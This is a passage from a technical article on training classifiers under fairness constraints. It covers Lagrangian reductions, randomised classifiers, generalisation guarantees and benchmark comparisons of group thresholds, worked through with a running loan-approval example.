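P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s) − P(Ŷ = 1) ≤ ε and P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s) ≤ ε.

The constraint compares each group's selection rate with the overall rate, so a bound of ε allows a gap of up to 2ε between two groups of equal size. Equalised odds has the same form but uses averages within each outcome. The event conditioned on must not depend on the classifier. This rules out requirements such as equal repayment rates among approved applicants, because changing the classifier changes who is approved.

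The second step is to allow randomised classifiers, which pick among several models at random. Their error and selection rates are weighted averages of those of the models, so the frontier becomes convex even when the class of models isn't. A suitable penalty weight then exists even for bounds that a penalty on single models would miss.

The third step is to form the Lagrangian, with a multiplier λₖ ≥ 0 for each inequality and a cap Λ on the sum of the multipliers. The algorithm then runs a two-player game in rounds. In each round, one player raises the multipliers of violated constraints and lowers those of constraints with slack, while the other trains a new model that minimises the Lagrangian at the current multipliers. For each decision, the final classifier randomly draws one of the models from all rounds.

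Training with fixed Lagrange multipliers is an ordinary problem because the Lagrangian is a sum over the training cases. The multipliers only change the loss from approving each person. With two groups of equal size, approving a member of A adds c to the loss, and approving a member of B subtracts c.

### One round by hand

Suppose the lender's Lagrange multipliers have reached c = 1.2, equivalent to a penalty weight of 0.6 on the gap. A wrong decision still adds 1 to the loss. Many learning algorithms accept only labels and weights, so each case gets the decision with the lower loss as its label and the difference between the two losses as its weight.

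| Past applicant | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving | New label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 1 | 1.2 | Refuse | 0.2 |
| A, defaulted | 0 | 2.2 | Refuse | 2.2 |
| B, repaid | 1 | −1.2 | Approve | 2.2 |
| B, defaulted | 0 | −0.2 | Approve | 0.2 |

Once c exceeds 1, everyone in A is labelled "refuse" and everyone in B is labelled "approve", and only the weights still reflect who repaid. In band 3, 8 of the 20 people from A and 12 of the 30 from B repay. The people from B contribute a weight of 12 × 2.2 + 18 × 0.2 = 30 in favour of approving the band, and the people from A contribute 8 × 0.2 + 12 × 2.2 = 28 against.

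| Band | Weight for approving | Weight for refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 16 | Approve |
| 2 | 32 | 24 | Approve |
| 3 | 30 | 28 | Approve |
| 4 | 16 | 20 | Refuse |

The new model approves bands 1 to 3, with a gap of 0.30. If the lender allows only 0.20, c keeps rising. When c is just above 4/3, the model switches to approving bands 2 to 4, with a gap of 0.30 in favour of B, and c falls again. A single model would alternate between the two rules forever, but the lottery averages them and approaches a mixture of five-sixths of the first rule and one-sixth of the second. This mixture has a gap of 0.20 and an error of 34.2%, the lowest error that any rule that doesn't use S can reach at that gap.

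### Convergence and early results

Agarwal and colleagues prove that for demographic parity with G groups, the game needs at most

16 Λ² ln(2G + 1) / ν²

rounds before neither player could gain more than ν by changing strategy. With two groups, Λ = 10 and ν = 0.01, that is about 26 million rounds. The algorithm need not run that long, because after each round it calculates how much either player could still gain and stops once the amount is small enough.

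The proof assumes that the learner finds the best model for every setting of the Lagrange multipliers on the fairness constraints. Practical learners such as logistic regression minimise a smooth loss, so each round still uses a surrogate, but the multipliers are updated using the model's actual decisions.

A developer who wants a single model can try a grid of values for c and pick one of the resulting models. Like a penalty, this approach can't reach every gap. The grid also grows quickly with the number of groups. With four groups, it has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds.

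The 2018 experiments used logistic regression and boosted decision trees on the Adult, COMPAS, law school and Dutch census data. The reductions approach matched or beat three older methods, within statistical uncertainty. Setting a separate threshold for each group almost removed the disparity but sometimes gave a higher error. Reweighting the data once before training often left substantial disparity, and relabelling cases near the boundary often gave a worse trade-off. Every method could use S as an input, so a lender who must ignore S can't infer from the comparison how much accuracy to expect. Zhang and colleagues have since extended the approach to decisions with more than two options, and proved that it converges to the optimal trade-off as the data grow.

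### True rates for the prices, smooth rates for the gradients

Neural networks learn by gradients, and selection rates have none. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, observe that only one of the two players needs them. Updating the model requires the slope of the constraints, but updating the prices requires only their values. In their "proxy-Lagrangian", the two players therefore use different functions:

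the model minimises λ₀ · loss + Σ λᵢ · (smooth violation of constraint i)
the prices maximise Σ λᵢ · (true violation of constraint i)

The weights λ₀, λ₁ and so on are non-negative and add up to 1, so increasing the weight on a constraint leaves less for the loss. SearchFair divides the work in the same way for a single constraint weight, which it finds by bisection.

Because the players have different objectives, the usual equilibrium is hard to compute. Cotter and colleagues prove that a weaker equilibrium is enough, and that the resulting lottery nearly satisfies the true constraints. Their accuracy guarantee is more modest. It compares the lottery with the best model that satisfies the smooth constraints, so in theory the method is no more accurate than using the surrogate for both players. Any advantage has to come from models that the true constraints allow but the smooth ones exclude.

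They also reduce the number of models that the final classifier chooses among at random. After training, they solve a linear program to find the best mixture of the saved models, which needs at most m + 1 models when there are m constraints.

They trained linear models on the Adult data under four equal-opportunity constraints. The true positive rates of women, men, black people and white people each had to be at least 95% of the overall rate. The table gives test results for the two groups that fell short of this bound without constraints.

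| Training | Error | Women's rate relative to overall | Black people's rate relative to overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Smooth rates for both players | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| True rates for the prices | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

The smooth constraints overstate every violation, so the model that used them for both players overcorrected and lost 1.3 points of accuracy. Using the true rates to set the multipliers met the target without a measurable rise in error. Both constrained randomised classifiers contained only three models. The two rates in the last row were exactly 95.0% on the training data but fell slightly below the bound on the test data.

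### Exact training

One can also optimise the true decisions directly, without a surrogate or a lottery. For the four-band lender, this just means comparing all 16 rules. Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024), in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, do it for linear models with a mixed-integer program, which contains ordinary variables for the model's weights w and a yes/no variable zᵢ for each person. For a cut-off b and a large number M, two constraints tie the variables together:

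wᵀxᵢ − b ≤ M zᵢ and wᵀxᵢ − b ≥ −M (1 − zᵢ).

A score above b forces zᵢ to 1, and a score below b forces it to 0. The selection rates are averages of the zᵢ, so the gap between the rates is linear in the zᵢ. To cover several cut-offs, the program needs a variable for every person at every cut-off.

The problem is NP-hard even with one cut-off and no loss function. Solvers use branch and bound, which lets each zᵢ take fractional values to get a lower bound on the objective. They then create two branches by fixing one person's decision to each of its possible values, and discard any branch whose lower bound is worse than the objective of a model already found. With the constraints above, the first lower bound is useless, because setting every zᵢ to one half makes the gap zero and leaves the weights free. The relaxed problem therefore returns the model trained without any fairness requirement.

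Deza and colleagues derive a tighter relaxation by linking each yes/no variable to that person's loss. This lets a solver handle moderately sized problems exactly. For larger ones, they either use the relaxation's solution directly or improve it one coordinate at a time. They report results competitive with other methods and much shorter training times. However, even an exact solution is exact only for the training sample, which may not be representative.

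### The objection to lotteries

A randomised classifier can approve one applicant and refuse another who is identical in every recorded respect. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, give an extreme example in which one model approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B, and a second does the opposite. Each model has a gap of 1, but choosing between them by coin toss gives a gap of 0. They conclude that a randomised classifier's measured fairness may not represent how fair it is.

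Whether this is a defect depends on what the requirement should protect. If it should protect people's chances, the coin toss is fair because everybody has a 50% chance, but it is useless because it ignores everything about the applicants. If people are entitled to a decision the lender can give reasons for, the lottery fails even when the chances are equal. Applicants could also improve their chances by reapplying. Someone with a one-in-three chance who applies three times has a 70% chance of at least one approval, so the lender would have to keep the first draw on file and reuse it.

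The main reply is that refusing to randomise can raise the error or even be impossible. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that for many populations and model classes, the only deterministic rules that satisfy equalised odds may be those that give everyone the same answer. For the lender without S, giving up the lottery raises the error at a gap of 0.20 from 34.2% to 37.5%. Some arbitrariness is also unavoidable with coarse scores, because applicants tie, and breaking ties by application number would be deterministic but hardly fairer than a lottery.

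Some lotteries are more objectionable than others. The reductions approach gives the lender a lottery that refuses a sixth of band 1, where nine in ten repay, and approves a sixth of band 4, where one in ten does. A lottery between "approve bands 1 to 3" and "approve everyone" has the same gap and error but never refuses anyone in band 1. A lender who has to use a lottery should clearly prefer the second, but an algorithm that compares them only on error and gap scores them equally.

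Cotter and colleagues suggest turning a small lottery into one rule by averaging or voting, which they acknowledge is a heuristic. In the loan example, voting breaks the bound. The rule that approves bands 1 to 3 gets five-sixths of the votes, so the majority vote reproduces that rule and its gap of 0.30. Bastian and colleagues derive guarantees for the majority vote itself, so the developer can check the rule that will make the decisions.

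### How many people it takes to see a gap

So far the bound applies to past applicants. Fukuchi and Sakuma (2015), in *Fairness-Aware Learning with Restriction of Universal Dependency using f-Divergences*, distinguish this empirical dependence from the dependence in the whole population, which is what matters for future applicants. For any f-divergence, they prove that with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

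population dependence ≤ estimated dependence + a · (fitting error) + k √(2t/n).

The method estimates how the joint probabilities differ from what they would be under independence, and the fitting error measures how far that estimate is from matching the sample. The factor a is a constant, and k depends on the divergence and on how extreme the probability ratios can be. The last term is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it requires four times as much data.

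For a selection-rate gap and a fixed rule, the size of the error is easy to work out. The standard error of the gap is

√( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ).

With 100 people per group and selection rates near one half, the standard error of the gap is √0.005, or about 0.07. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, so an observed gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of up to 0.14 in either direction. To estimate the gap to within ±0.02, the lender needs about 4,800 people per group, which comes from solving 1.96 × √(0.5/n) = 0.02 for n.

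When the groups differ in size, the same precision takes more people in total. If B makes up 10% of applicants, it takes about 2,700 people from B and 24,000 from A. Equal opportunity requires still more applicants, because it compares only people who repay. In the loan example, 39% of group B repay, so finding 4,800 repayers takes about 12,300 applicants from that group.

This arithmetic assumes that the rule was chosen without using the data, but training uses the data to choose the rule. With samples of 100 per group, a rule with a true gap of 0.10 has about a 1 in 12 chance of showing an observed gap within 0.02 of zero. If the lender tries 20 such rules whose sampling errors are independent, the chance that at least one has an observed gap this small is 83%. A training algorithm compares far more than 20 rules, and the constraint makes it favour those whose sampling errors hide the gap.

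### What the finite-sample guarantees promise

Donini and colleagues' guarantee shows how learning theory deals with this selection. Let r(n) be a limit on the difference between the sample loss and the true loss that holds, with high probability, for every model in F at once. Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of people with the favourable outcome in each group. Donini and colleagues train with a looser bound than the one they want:

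ε̂ = ε + r(n_A) + r(n_B).

The best truly ε-fair model may look less fair than it is in the sample, and the slack makes sure that training does not exclude it. The trained model's true gap can then exceed ε̂ by the same amount again. The guarantee is therefore

excess risk ≤ 2 r(n) and true gap ≤ ε + 2 [r(n_A) + r(n_B)].

This result shows that both accuracy and fairness approach their targets as the data grow, but it does not guarantee that the model complies with ε. A lender with a legal limit should therefore train with a bound tighter than ε, rather than a looser one. Setting ε̂ = ε − r(n_A) − r(n_B) keeps the true gap within ε with high probability, provided some model meets the tighter bound, but it may exclude the most accurate fair model.

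Agarwal and colleagues prove a similar result for their randomised classifier. Its error exceeds that of the best fair randomised classifier by at most 2ν plus a term that typically shrinks like 1/√n. Each constraint may exceed its limit by (1 + 2ν)/Λ, plus terms that shrink like 1/√m, where m is the group's size. The (1 + 2ν)/Λ term arises because the algorithm caps the Lagrange multipliers. With Λ = 10 it is about 0.10, as large as many bounds a regulator might set. Reducing it to 0.01 takes Λ = 100, which multiplies the worst-case number of rounds by 100.

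Both results assume that the training cases are drawn independently from the population the model will later face, that F is limited enough for sample averages to be reliable for all its models at once, and that training solves the stated problem. Donini and colleagues' convex method solves a substitute problem, so their guarantee covers the gap in decisions only with an added term for the discrepancy between scores and decisions.

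Woodworth and colleagues show that the dependence on the richness of the class F is real and not just a weakness of the proofs. They construct cases in which, with probability at least one half, a constraint imposed only in training leaves a true violation that grows with the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class. They therefore split the data, using the first half to train a model under an approximate constraint and the second half to adjust its decisions. The adjustment has only four numbers to estimate, the chance of approval for each combination of group and original decision, so the limit on unfairness no longer depends on how complex the original model was. It requires S at decision time and usually makes some decisions at random.

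Woodworth and colleagues show that training without the constraint and adjusting the predictions afterwards can make them much less accurate than necessary. Suppose group membership predicts the outcome correctly 95% of the time and another feature does so 90% of the time. The most accurate yes/no rule uses only group membership. Because that rule ignores the other feature, no later adjustment that satisfies equalised odds can do better than random guessing. A rule that used the other feature instead would satisfy equalised odds with an error of 10%.

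A variant of the proxy-Lagrangian also splits the data, but uses both parts during training. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018), the model learns from a training set, while the Lagrange multipliers are updated using constraint violations on a separate validation set. If the model satisfies a constraint only by fitting the training sample, that constraint's multiplier keeps rising. Each multiplier update reveals a little about the validation set, so a final check still needs data not used to update the model or the multipliers.

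### A worst-case limit on computation

Some obstacles are computational, and more data cannot remove them. Woodworth and colleagues consider linear classifiers whose yes/no decisions must satisfy equalised odds. They prove that, in the worst case, it takes exponential time to get within 1/8 of the best hinge loss while keeping the differences between groups in true and false positive rates below 1/8. The result holds even if the algorithm may return a randomised or non-linear classifier.

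The proof assumes that refuting random K-XOR formulas is hard. Such a formula is a list of equations, each stating whether an odd or even number of K yes/no variables are true. Refuting it means proving that no assignment comes close to satisfying all the equations. The proof takes a prediction problem known to be hard under this assumption and uses it as the data for one group. The other group has only two kinds of people, chosen so that equal error rates force accurate predictions on the first group.

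If the assumption is right, the theorem rules out a fast algorithm for fair training that works for every population. Fair training may still be feasible on ordinary data, because the theorem concerns specially constructed populations. The theorem is also consistent with the guarantee of Agarwal and colleagues, which assumes that each weighted training problem can be solved. Woodworth and colleagues respond by weakening equalised odds to a condition on second moments, similar to the covariance constraint. This weaker condition makes training efficient for linear predictors with a convex loss.

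### Small groups and models that memorise

All of these guarantees weaken as groups get smaller, and combining attributes shrinks groups quickly. Dividing 10,000 applicants evenly by two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands gives 40 groups of 250. Even if a perfectly fair rule approves half of each group's population, the largest difference between any two groups' observed approval rates will be about 14 percentage points on average, so a developer who forces all 40 observed rates close together is mostly fitting noise.

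Measuring unfairness by joint probabilities can hide the problem. An example is the share of all applicants who belong to B, would repay and are refused. If B is rare, this share stays small however badly the model treats the group. Woodworth and colleagues therefore compare rates within groups, and note that doing so gives developers an incentive to collect more data on minorities.

Large neural networks can classify every training case correctly. When they do, they already satisfy equalised odds, so the constraint has no effect in training. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FIFA*, trained image classifiers on the CelebA photographs and found that the difference between training and test results was more than ten times larger for equalised odds than for the error rate.

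Deng and colleagues respond by requiring the model to classify training examples from small subgroups by a larger margin. Their loss subtracts an amount from the correct class's score, and this amount is larger for subgroups with fewer examples. In their experiments, this made fairness carry over better to test data in both simple and large models. The method can't supply information about kinds of people missing from the sample.

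Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in networks trained on COMPAS, especially with little data. Some fairness penalties doubled the difference between training and test fairness compared with ordinary training. Their bound for demographic parity contains the factor 1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2), which is smallest when the groups are the same size, so they tried drawing half of each training batch from each group. With sex as the protected attribute and 2,500 training cases, the test gap fell from 0.026 to 0.003 under a penalty on the gap in averages, and from 0.098 to 0.008 under HSIC. Under the prejudice remover, it fell only from 0.136 to 0.126.

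Less overfitting may be only part of the explanation. Without balancing, the HSIC model's gap was about 0.10 with both 250 and 2,500 training cases, although overfitting should shrink with more data. HSIC is also larger when two groups are equal in size, so balanced batches act partly like a higher λ. Balancing takes little extra work and is worth trying, but Laakom and colleagues' results don't separate the two effects.

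### Guarantees for any distribution

Recent work aims for guarantees that a developer can calculate without knowing anything about the population's distribution. Bastian and colleagues use PAC-Bayesian theory, which compares the final lottery over models with one chosen before seeing the data. Let KL be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two lotteries and q the accepted probability of failure. They extend an earlier result by Oneto and others to a general gap in group rates:

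true gap ≤ observed gap + √[(KL + ln(4√n_A/q)) / (2n_A)] + √[(KL + ln(4√n_B/q)) / (2n_B)].

KL grows and the guarantee weakens as the training data change the lottery more. Even with KL = 0 and q = 0.05, the two added terms total 0.37 with 100 people per group and 0.06 with 4,800. The second figure is three times the ±0.02 of the simple calculation because the guarantee has to hold for every lottery that training might have produced. Bastian and colleagues derive a sharper version, which helps most when the rates are far from one half. They also use the guarantee as the training objective, so the model comes with limits on both its error and its unfairness.

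Adjusting a finished model allows simpler guarantees, since few quantities remain to be learned. Charpentier and colleagues prove that their limit on the fairness violation at chosen cut-offs does not depend on the quality of the original regression model. The guarantee needs only a sample of people whose group is known, without their outcomes, and that sample must grow faster than the square of the number of possible prediction values. *Set to Be Fair* (2025) proves a similar result for classifiers that may return several possible labels. In both cases, a poor original model can still lead to poor predictions.

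For learned models in general, *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives two conditions under which parity in training carries over to the population. The information that the model retains about the features and groups of people in the training data must grow more slowly than the number of those people, and no group's share may shrink to zero. Hiding the protected attribute from the model does not guarantee that parity carries over, because the model can still overfit the other features.

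A "distribution-free" guarantee holds for any population, as long as that population stays the same. If the lender approves bands 1 to 3 and a recession moves 10 of B's 100 applicants from band 3 to band 4, the gap rises from 0.30 to 0.40, and more data from before the recession would not have prevented it. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) addresses this by limiting both the initial level of unfairness and how fast it can change as the make-up of the population shifts. Training covers a range of possible shifts, and a broader range gives a stronger guarantee. The developer still has to decide in advance which changes are plausible.

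## What experiments show about the cost in accuracy

To measure the accuracy–fairness frontier, researchers train a model at each of many values of ε or λ. They then plot each model's error against the dependence between its predictions and the protected attribute, both measured on people held out of training. A careful study trains the models on one part of the data, chooses among their settings on a second, and computes the plotted values on a third. Without the second part, researchers pick the best of many models on the same data they report, which tends to make the results look too good because the chosen model did well partly by luck.

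A frontier should also be compared with a simple baseline. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, describe one from an earlier benchmark, Fairea. It changes a model's decisions at random until they are fair enough. For the lender, this could mean approving a randomly chosen half of all applicants and applying the most accurate rule to the rest, which halves the gap to 0.20 and gives an error of 35.0%. At that gap, the best rule that ignores S has an error of 34.2%, hardly better than the baseline, while the best rule that uses S has an error of 24.5%.

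### What can distort a comparison

Comparing fairness methods applied to different underlying models can be misleading, and Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, consider this a common error in fairness research. Suppose a constrained neural network is 80% accurate, and a logistic regression with group thresholds is 78% accurate at the same gap. If the network's scores would have given 83% without a constraint and the logistic regression's 79% without group thresholds, fairness reduced accuracy by three points in the network and by only one in the logistic regression.

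Their remedy, unprocessing, takes the scores of a constrained model and picks the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, with no fairness requirement. Comparing methods after this step shows which produced better scores. Unprocessing works only if constrained training has kept the ranking of people within each group. If a model scores band 1 below band 4, as the lender's did under a zero covariance bound, no choice of thresholds restores the original rule.

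Cruz and Hardt also object to comparing methods at different levels of fairness. Software for group thresholds usually enforces exact equality, while constrained training leaves some violation. In the loan example, group thresholds have an error of 27.5% at a gap of zero and 25.5% at a gap of 0.10, so another method with a gap of 0.10 would gain a two-point advantage just from the larger gap. Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted violation of equalised odds.

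Data preparation can matter more than the choice of method. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, found that the accuracies earlier papers had reported for the Adult data differed by up to 17 percentage points. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, give an example of such an effect. They tested a method that modifies the features so that each has the same distribution in every group. Support vector machines trained on the modified data were consistently more accurate when the protected attribute had two categories than when it had several.

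Chance affects the gap more than it affects accuracy. The table shows results from Han and colleagues for training without a fairness requirement. Each entry is the mean and standard deviation over ten runs with different data splits and random seeds.

| Data and protected attribute | Accuracy (%) | Selection-rate gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 85.4 ± 0.3 | 16.7 ± 0.7 |
| COMPAS, race | 67.1 ± 1.1 | 16.8 ± 3.5 |
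| Bank marketing, age | 91.2 ± 0.6 | 10.9 ± 4.3 |
| German credit, sex | 75.4 ± 2.0 | 7.4 ± 4.4 |
| Census employment, sex | 81.6 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.2 |

Estimates of the gap in selection rates are noisier than estimates of accuracy because the smaller group limits their precision. In a test sample of 1,000 people with 200 in the smaller group, the standard error is 1.5 points for an accuracy near 67% and about 4 points for a gap between selection rates near one half. If the gaps for two methods differ by three points on a single split of COMPAS, the difference may be due to chance.

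Han and colleagues advise against using the last three datasets in the table to study fairness, because the gap is either tiny or unstable. That advice depends on the measure. The employment model selects men and women at nearly equal rates, but it violates equalised odds by 10.8 points, with little variation between runs.

Cruz and Hardt exclude COMPAS and German credit for other reasons. They cite work that found that COMPAS has measurement bias and contains features that leak information about the outcome. The German data cover only 1,000 people, date from 1973–1975, and are coded in a way that means a person's sex can't be reliably determined. Much of the evidence on fairness constraints still comes from these two datasets.

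Another mistake is to evaluate scores when the method was built for decisions. A common measure for scores is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the favourable outcome scores higher than one without it, counting ties as half. In the loan example, the AUROC is 0.84 for the four bands but 0.78 for the lender's decisions, because the decisions do not distinguish band 1 from band 2 or band 3 from band 4.

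Defrance and colleagues found a larger drop when they predicted public health insurance coverage for 1.1 million Americans. The model without a fairness requirement had an AUROC of 81.2%, while using group thresholds gave an AUROC between 68% and 70%, even when the fairness limit was loose. When the protected attribute had two categories, however, about 79% of decisions were correct with either method.

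The results also depend on the cut-off. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) evaluates a logistic regression on the Adult data at a range of cut-offs. The equal-opportunity gap fluctuated considerably, especially at middle cut-offs, so a comparison at one cut-off may not hold at the next. Reweighting the training cases kept most fairness measures closer to zero over the whole range. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, stayed about the same.

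### No method wins everywhere

In one of the first large comparisons, Friedler and colleagues tested four fairness methods, including the covariance constraint and the prejudice remover, on five datasets with ten random splits each. No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on all the datasets. When sex was the protected attribute in the Adult data, the covariance constraint arguably balanced fairness and accuracy best, but its ratio of selection rates varied widely between splits.

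Han and colleagues compared methods that act during training, using 45,079 runs on 14 datasets of tables and images, plus a test on text. They rescaled each result by that of the unconstrained model to show all the datasets on one plot. A penalty based on HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence, had the best overall trade-off on tables but did relatively worse on images. A larger penalty weight generally produced a smaller gap for every method except adversarial training, whose results were scattered with no visible trade-off curve.

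Later tests on Adult by Liu and colleagues matched the earlier results for the adversary but not for HSIC, which left a larger selection-rate gap than the plain gap penalty. The two studies tuned the penalties and summarised the results differently, and either ranking could change with different baselines. *BiMi Sheets* reports that researchers often compare new methods with a small set of established ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019, and argues that no general leaderboard is possible because the right definition of fairness depends on the application.

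*FairRF* (2026), the newest comparison of this kind, still found no overall winner. It counts how often each method gives a result that no other method beats on both fairness and predictive performance. Reweighting the data before a logistic regression did best on the selection-rate gap, while a method that adjusts the output of a random forest did best on the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. No method clearly won on equal opportunity. The paper's own search method did well when performance was measured by accuracy or by the Matthews correlation, which accounts for true and false positives and negatives.

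The success of reweighting suggests that a developer who wants a moderate reduction should try it before more complicated methods, though it may not be enough for a strict limit. Defrance and colleagues tested four other methods that alter the data before training, and these rarely reached the lowest violations at any setting. One of them, which learns a new representation of each person, reached some strict limits, but its AUROC fell from 81.2% to 63.0%.

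In a test with strict limits on several attributes at once, each group's selection rate had to be within 10% of the overall rate, for each attribute separately. Only two of the ten methods met these limits. Group thresholds had an accuracy of 77.5%, just over a percentage point below the unconstrained model, while the reductions approach had 49.6%.

### Group thresholds against constrained training

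Cruz and Hardt tested whether any method beats the simplest one, which is to train the most accurate model possible and then set a threshold for each group. They used five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, each with between 0.6 million and 2.3 million people and four racial groups. The fairness criterion was equalised odds. They combined four kinds of model with five fairness methods, for 20 combinations including the unconstrained models, and trained each with 50 random settings.

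For each task, this produced 1,000 models. Cruz and Hardt unprocessed them all on validation data, picked the most accurate one, and computed its best group thresholds for every permitted violation in steps of 0.01. On test data, the thresholded versions of that single model were at least as accurate as any of the 1,000 models at the same level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals. The result held in all 11 evaluations, which covered 11,000 models and included variants with two racial groups and a separate medical dataset.

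The chosen model was always a form of gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, but in three of the five tasks it was trained with a fairness method. In those tasks the fairness method helped by producing more accurate scores, and the thresholds then set the level of fairness. The reductions approach took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosting.

This fits the theory, because using a separate threshold for each group is nearly optimal when the scores are close to the true probabilities, and gradient boosting probably produces such scores on large tables. In the counterexample by Woodworth and colleagues, adjusting a finished model reduces it to guessing, but that model is a yes/no predictor that has already discarded a useful feature. Cruz and Hardt found no sign of such cases in their data, but they did not test images or text.

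Results from June 2026 are less one-sided. Sakata and Fukuchi compared group thresholds with two methods that retrain a neural network for each fairness level, EPO and FairBiNN. They used demographic parity and included two datasets of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace. Their main score is the hypervolume, the area between a method's points and the worst corner of the plot, where accuracy is low and the gap is large. A second score measures the area from the best corner and is high if a method produces poor results at some settings. Each cell gives the hypervolume (higher is better), then the second score (lower is better).

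| Data | Group thresholds | EPO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.73; 0.26 | 0.77; 0.46 | 0.69; 0.38 |
| UTKFace | 0.82; 0.16 | 0.85; 0.44 | 0.89; 0.26 |
| Adult | 0.79; 0.25 | 0.72; 0.48 | 0.76; 0.35 |
| COMPAS | 0.76; 0.17 | 0.82; 0.22 | 0.84; 0.22 |

By the main score, group thresholds did best on Adult but worse than both retrained methods on UTKFace and COMPAS. They had the fewest poor results on all four datasets. The COMPAS result is weak evidence, because the difference of 0.08 from FairBiNN is about one standard deviation over five runs. The hypervolumes also combine the quality of the underlying network with the quality of the fairness adjustment, which unprocessing is meant to separate. Even so, the result on UTKFace's photographs is a reason not to extend Cruz and Hardt's conclusion beyond tabular data.

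Sakata and Fukuchi's method combines the two approaches. It trains the network so that applicants whose decisions depend on the fairness level have scores close to the fairest threshold, and then applies group thresholds. It had the highest hypervolume on CelebA and Adult and the fewest poor results on every dataset, although its lead over plain thresholds on Adult was small.

### The reply that thresholds need S

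Group thresholds require the protected attribute of every person the model scores. Defrance and colleagues note that this is often infeasible, and a lender subject to American disparate-treatment law may not be allowed to use the attribute at all. A lender without S therefore can't use Cruz and Hardt's result to choose a method. Such a lender may also lose far more accuracy, as in the loan example.

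Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extend the result that group thresholds are optimal to a wide range of fairness measures, whatever technique produced the rule. They also give an example in which a model trained with a fairness objective, but without S as an input, learned to apply different thresholds to the groups because other features revealed the group.

Their analysis also lets developers estimate the best possible frontier without training any fair models. The frontier depends only on how the probabilities of the outcome are distributed in each group. The developer estimates these distributions, tries a grid of thresholds for each group, and keeps the combinations that no other combination beats on both accuracy and fairness. Their synthetic example had four million combinations, each of which required only simple sums to evaluate.

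For a lender who may not use S, the gap between this frontier and the results of blind training includes both the accuracy lost by withholding S and any shortcomings of the training. A benchmark for such lenders should therefore withhold S from every method at decision time. Where the law and the data allow the use of S, group thresholds on the best available model are the sensible default for tabular data, because they take little compute and are easy to change.

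### Whether there is a trade-off at all

A fairness bound excludes some rules, so the most accurate rule that satisfies it can't be more accurate than the most accurate rule overall. It is strictly less accurate if every rule with the highest accuracy violates the bound. This argument holds when both rules are the best of their class and accuracy is measured on the same population and outcomes.

Trained models are not exactly the best in their class, so a constrained model can be more accurate than an unconstrained one. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, some fairness methods had higher test accuracy than unconstrained gradient boosting. They suggest that extra computation may explain this, since some of these methods take far longer to train. Other researchers they cite argue that fairness constraints can improve learning when labels are noisy or the population changes. Either way, the gain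 means that the unconstrained model had room for improvement, which is compatible with the argument above.

The loss in accuracy depends on the fairness criterion. Friedler and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise and fall with fairness measures that compare error rates, and concluded that it trades off mainly against measures based on selection rates. A perfect predictor already satisfies equal opportunity, so imposing that criterion would not reduce its accuracy. Exact parity in selection rates would force a lender with perfect predictions to make 27 deliberate mistakes in 200 decisions, an error rate of 13.5%.

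The best-known evidence of small losses comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani's *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2021). They studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that could help only a limited number of people. After training, they adjusted the selection by group so that people in need had similar chances of being chosen across groups. This substantially reduced the disparities, with a negligible loss of accuracy among the people selected.

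Those conditions favour a small loss. The programmes could use group membership in the selection, the criterion resembled equal opportunity, and the number of places was fixed. Equalising the groups means replacing some people just above the cut-off with others just below it, and if the scores are finely graded, these people have almost the same probability of needing help. The loss is larger with coarse scores. If the lender can fund 100 loans and uses S to equalise true positive rates, the share of loans that borrowers repay falls from 80% to 76%. The policy results don't show that the loss would be as small for a rule that can't use group membership, or for one that must equalise selection rates.

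### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

A fair model may also look inaccurate because the outcomes used to measure accuracy are biased against a group, and its predictions differ from those biased records. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) made this argument with synthetic data in *Unlocking Fairness*. Blum and Stangl (2020), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that under certain kinds of bias, training on the biased records with an equal-opportunity constraint can recover the most accurate rule for the true outcomes.

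In a variant of the loan example, both groups have 25 people in each band and repay at the same rates as before, but the records wrongly show a default for a random 40% of the people in B who repaid. In band 2, B's recorded repayment rate is then 42% instead of 70%, so a lender who uses S and trusts the records refuses people from B in that band.

| Bands approved | Error according to the records | True error |
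|---|---|---|
| A: 1 and 2; B: 1 | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| A: 1 and 2; B: 1 and 2 | 28.0% | 22.5% |

The random mistakes remove the same share of repayers from each of B's bands, so the true positive rate calculated from the records is still correct. An equal-opportunity constraint on the records therefore excludes the first rule and allows the second, which is the most accurate of the allowed rules when measured on the records. Measured that way, the constraint adds two points to the error, but it actually removes five. Demographic parity and withholding S both lead to the same rule here because the groups don't differ in their bands.

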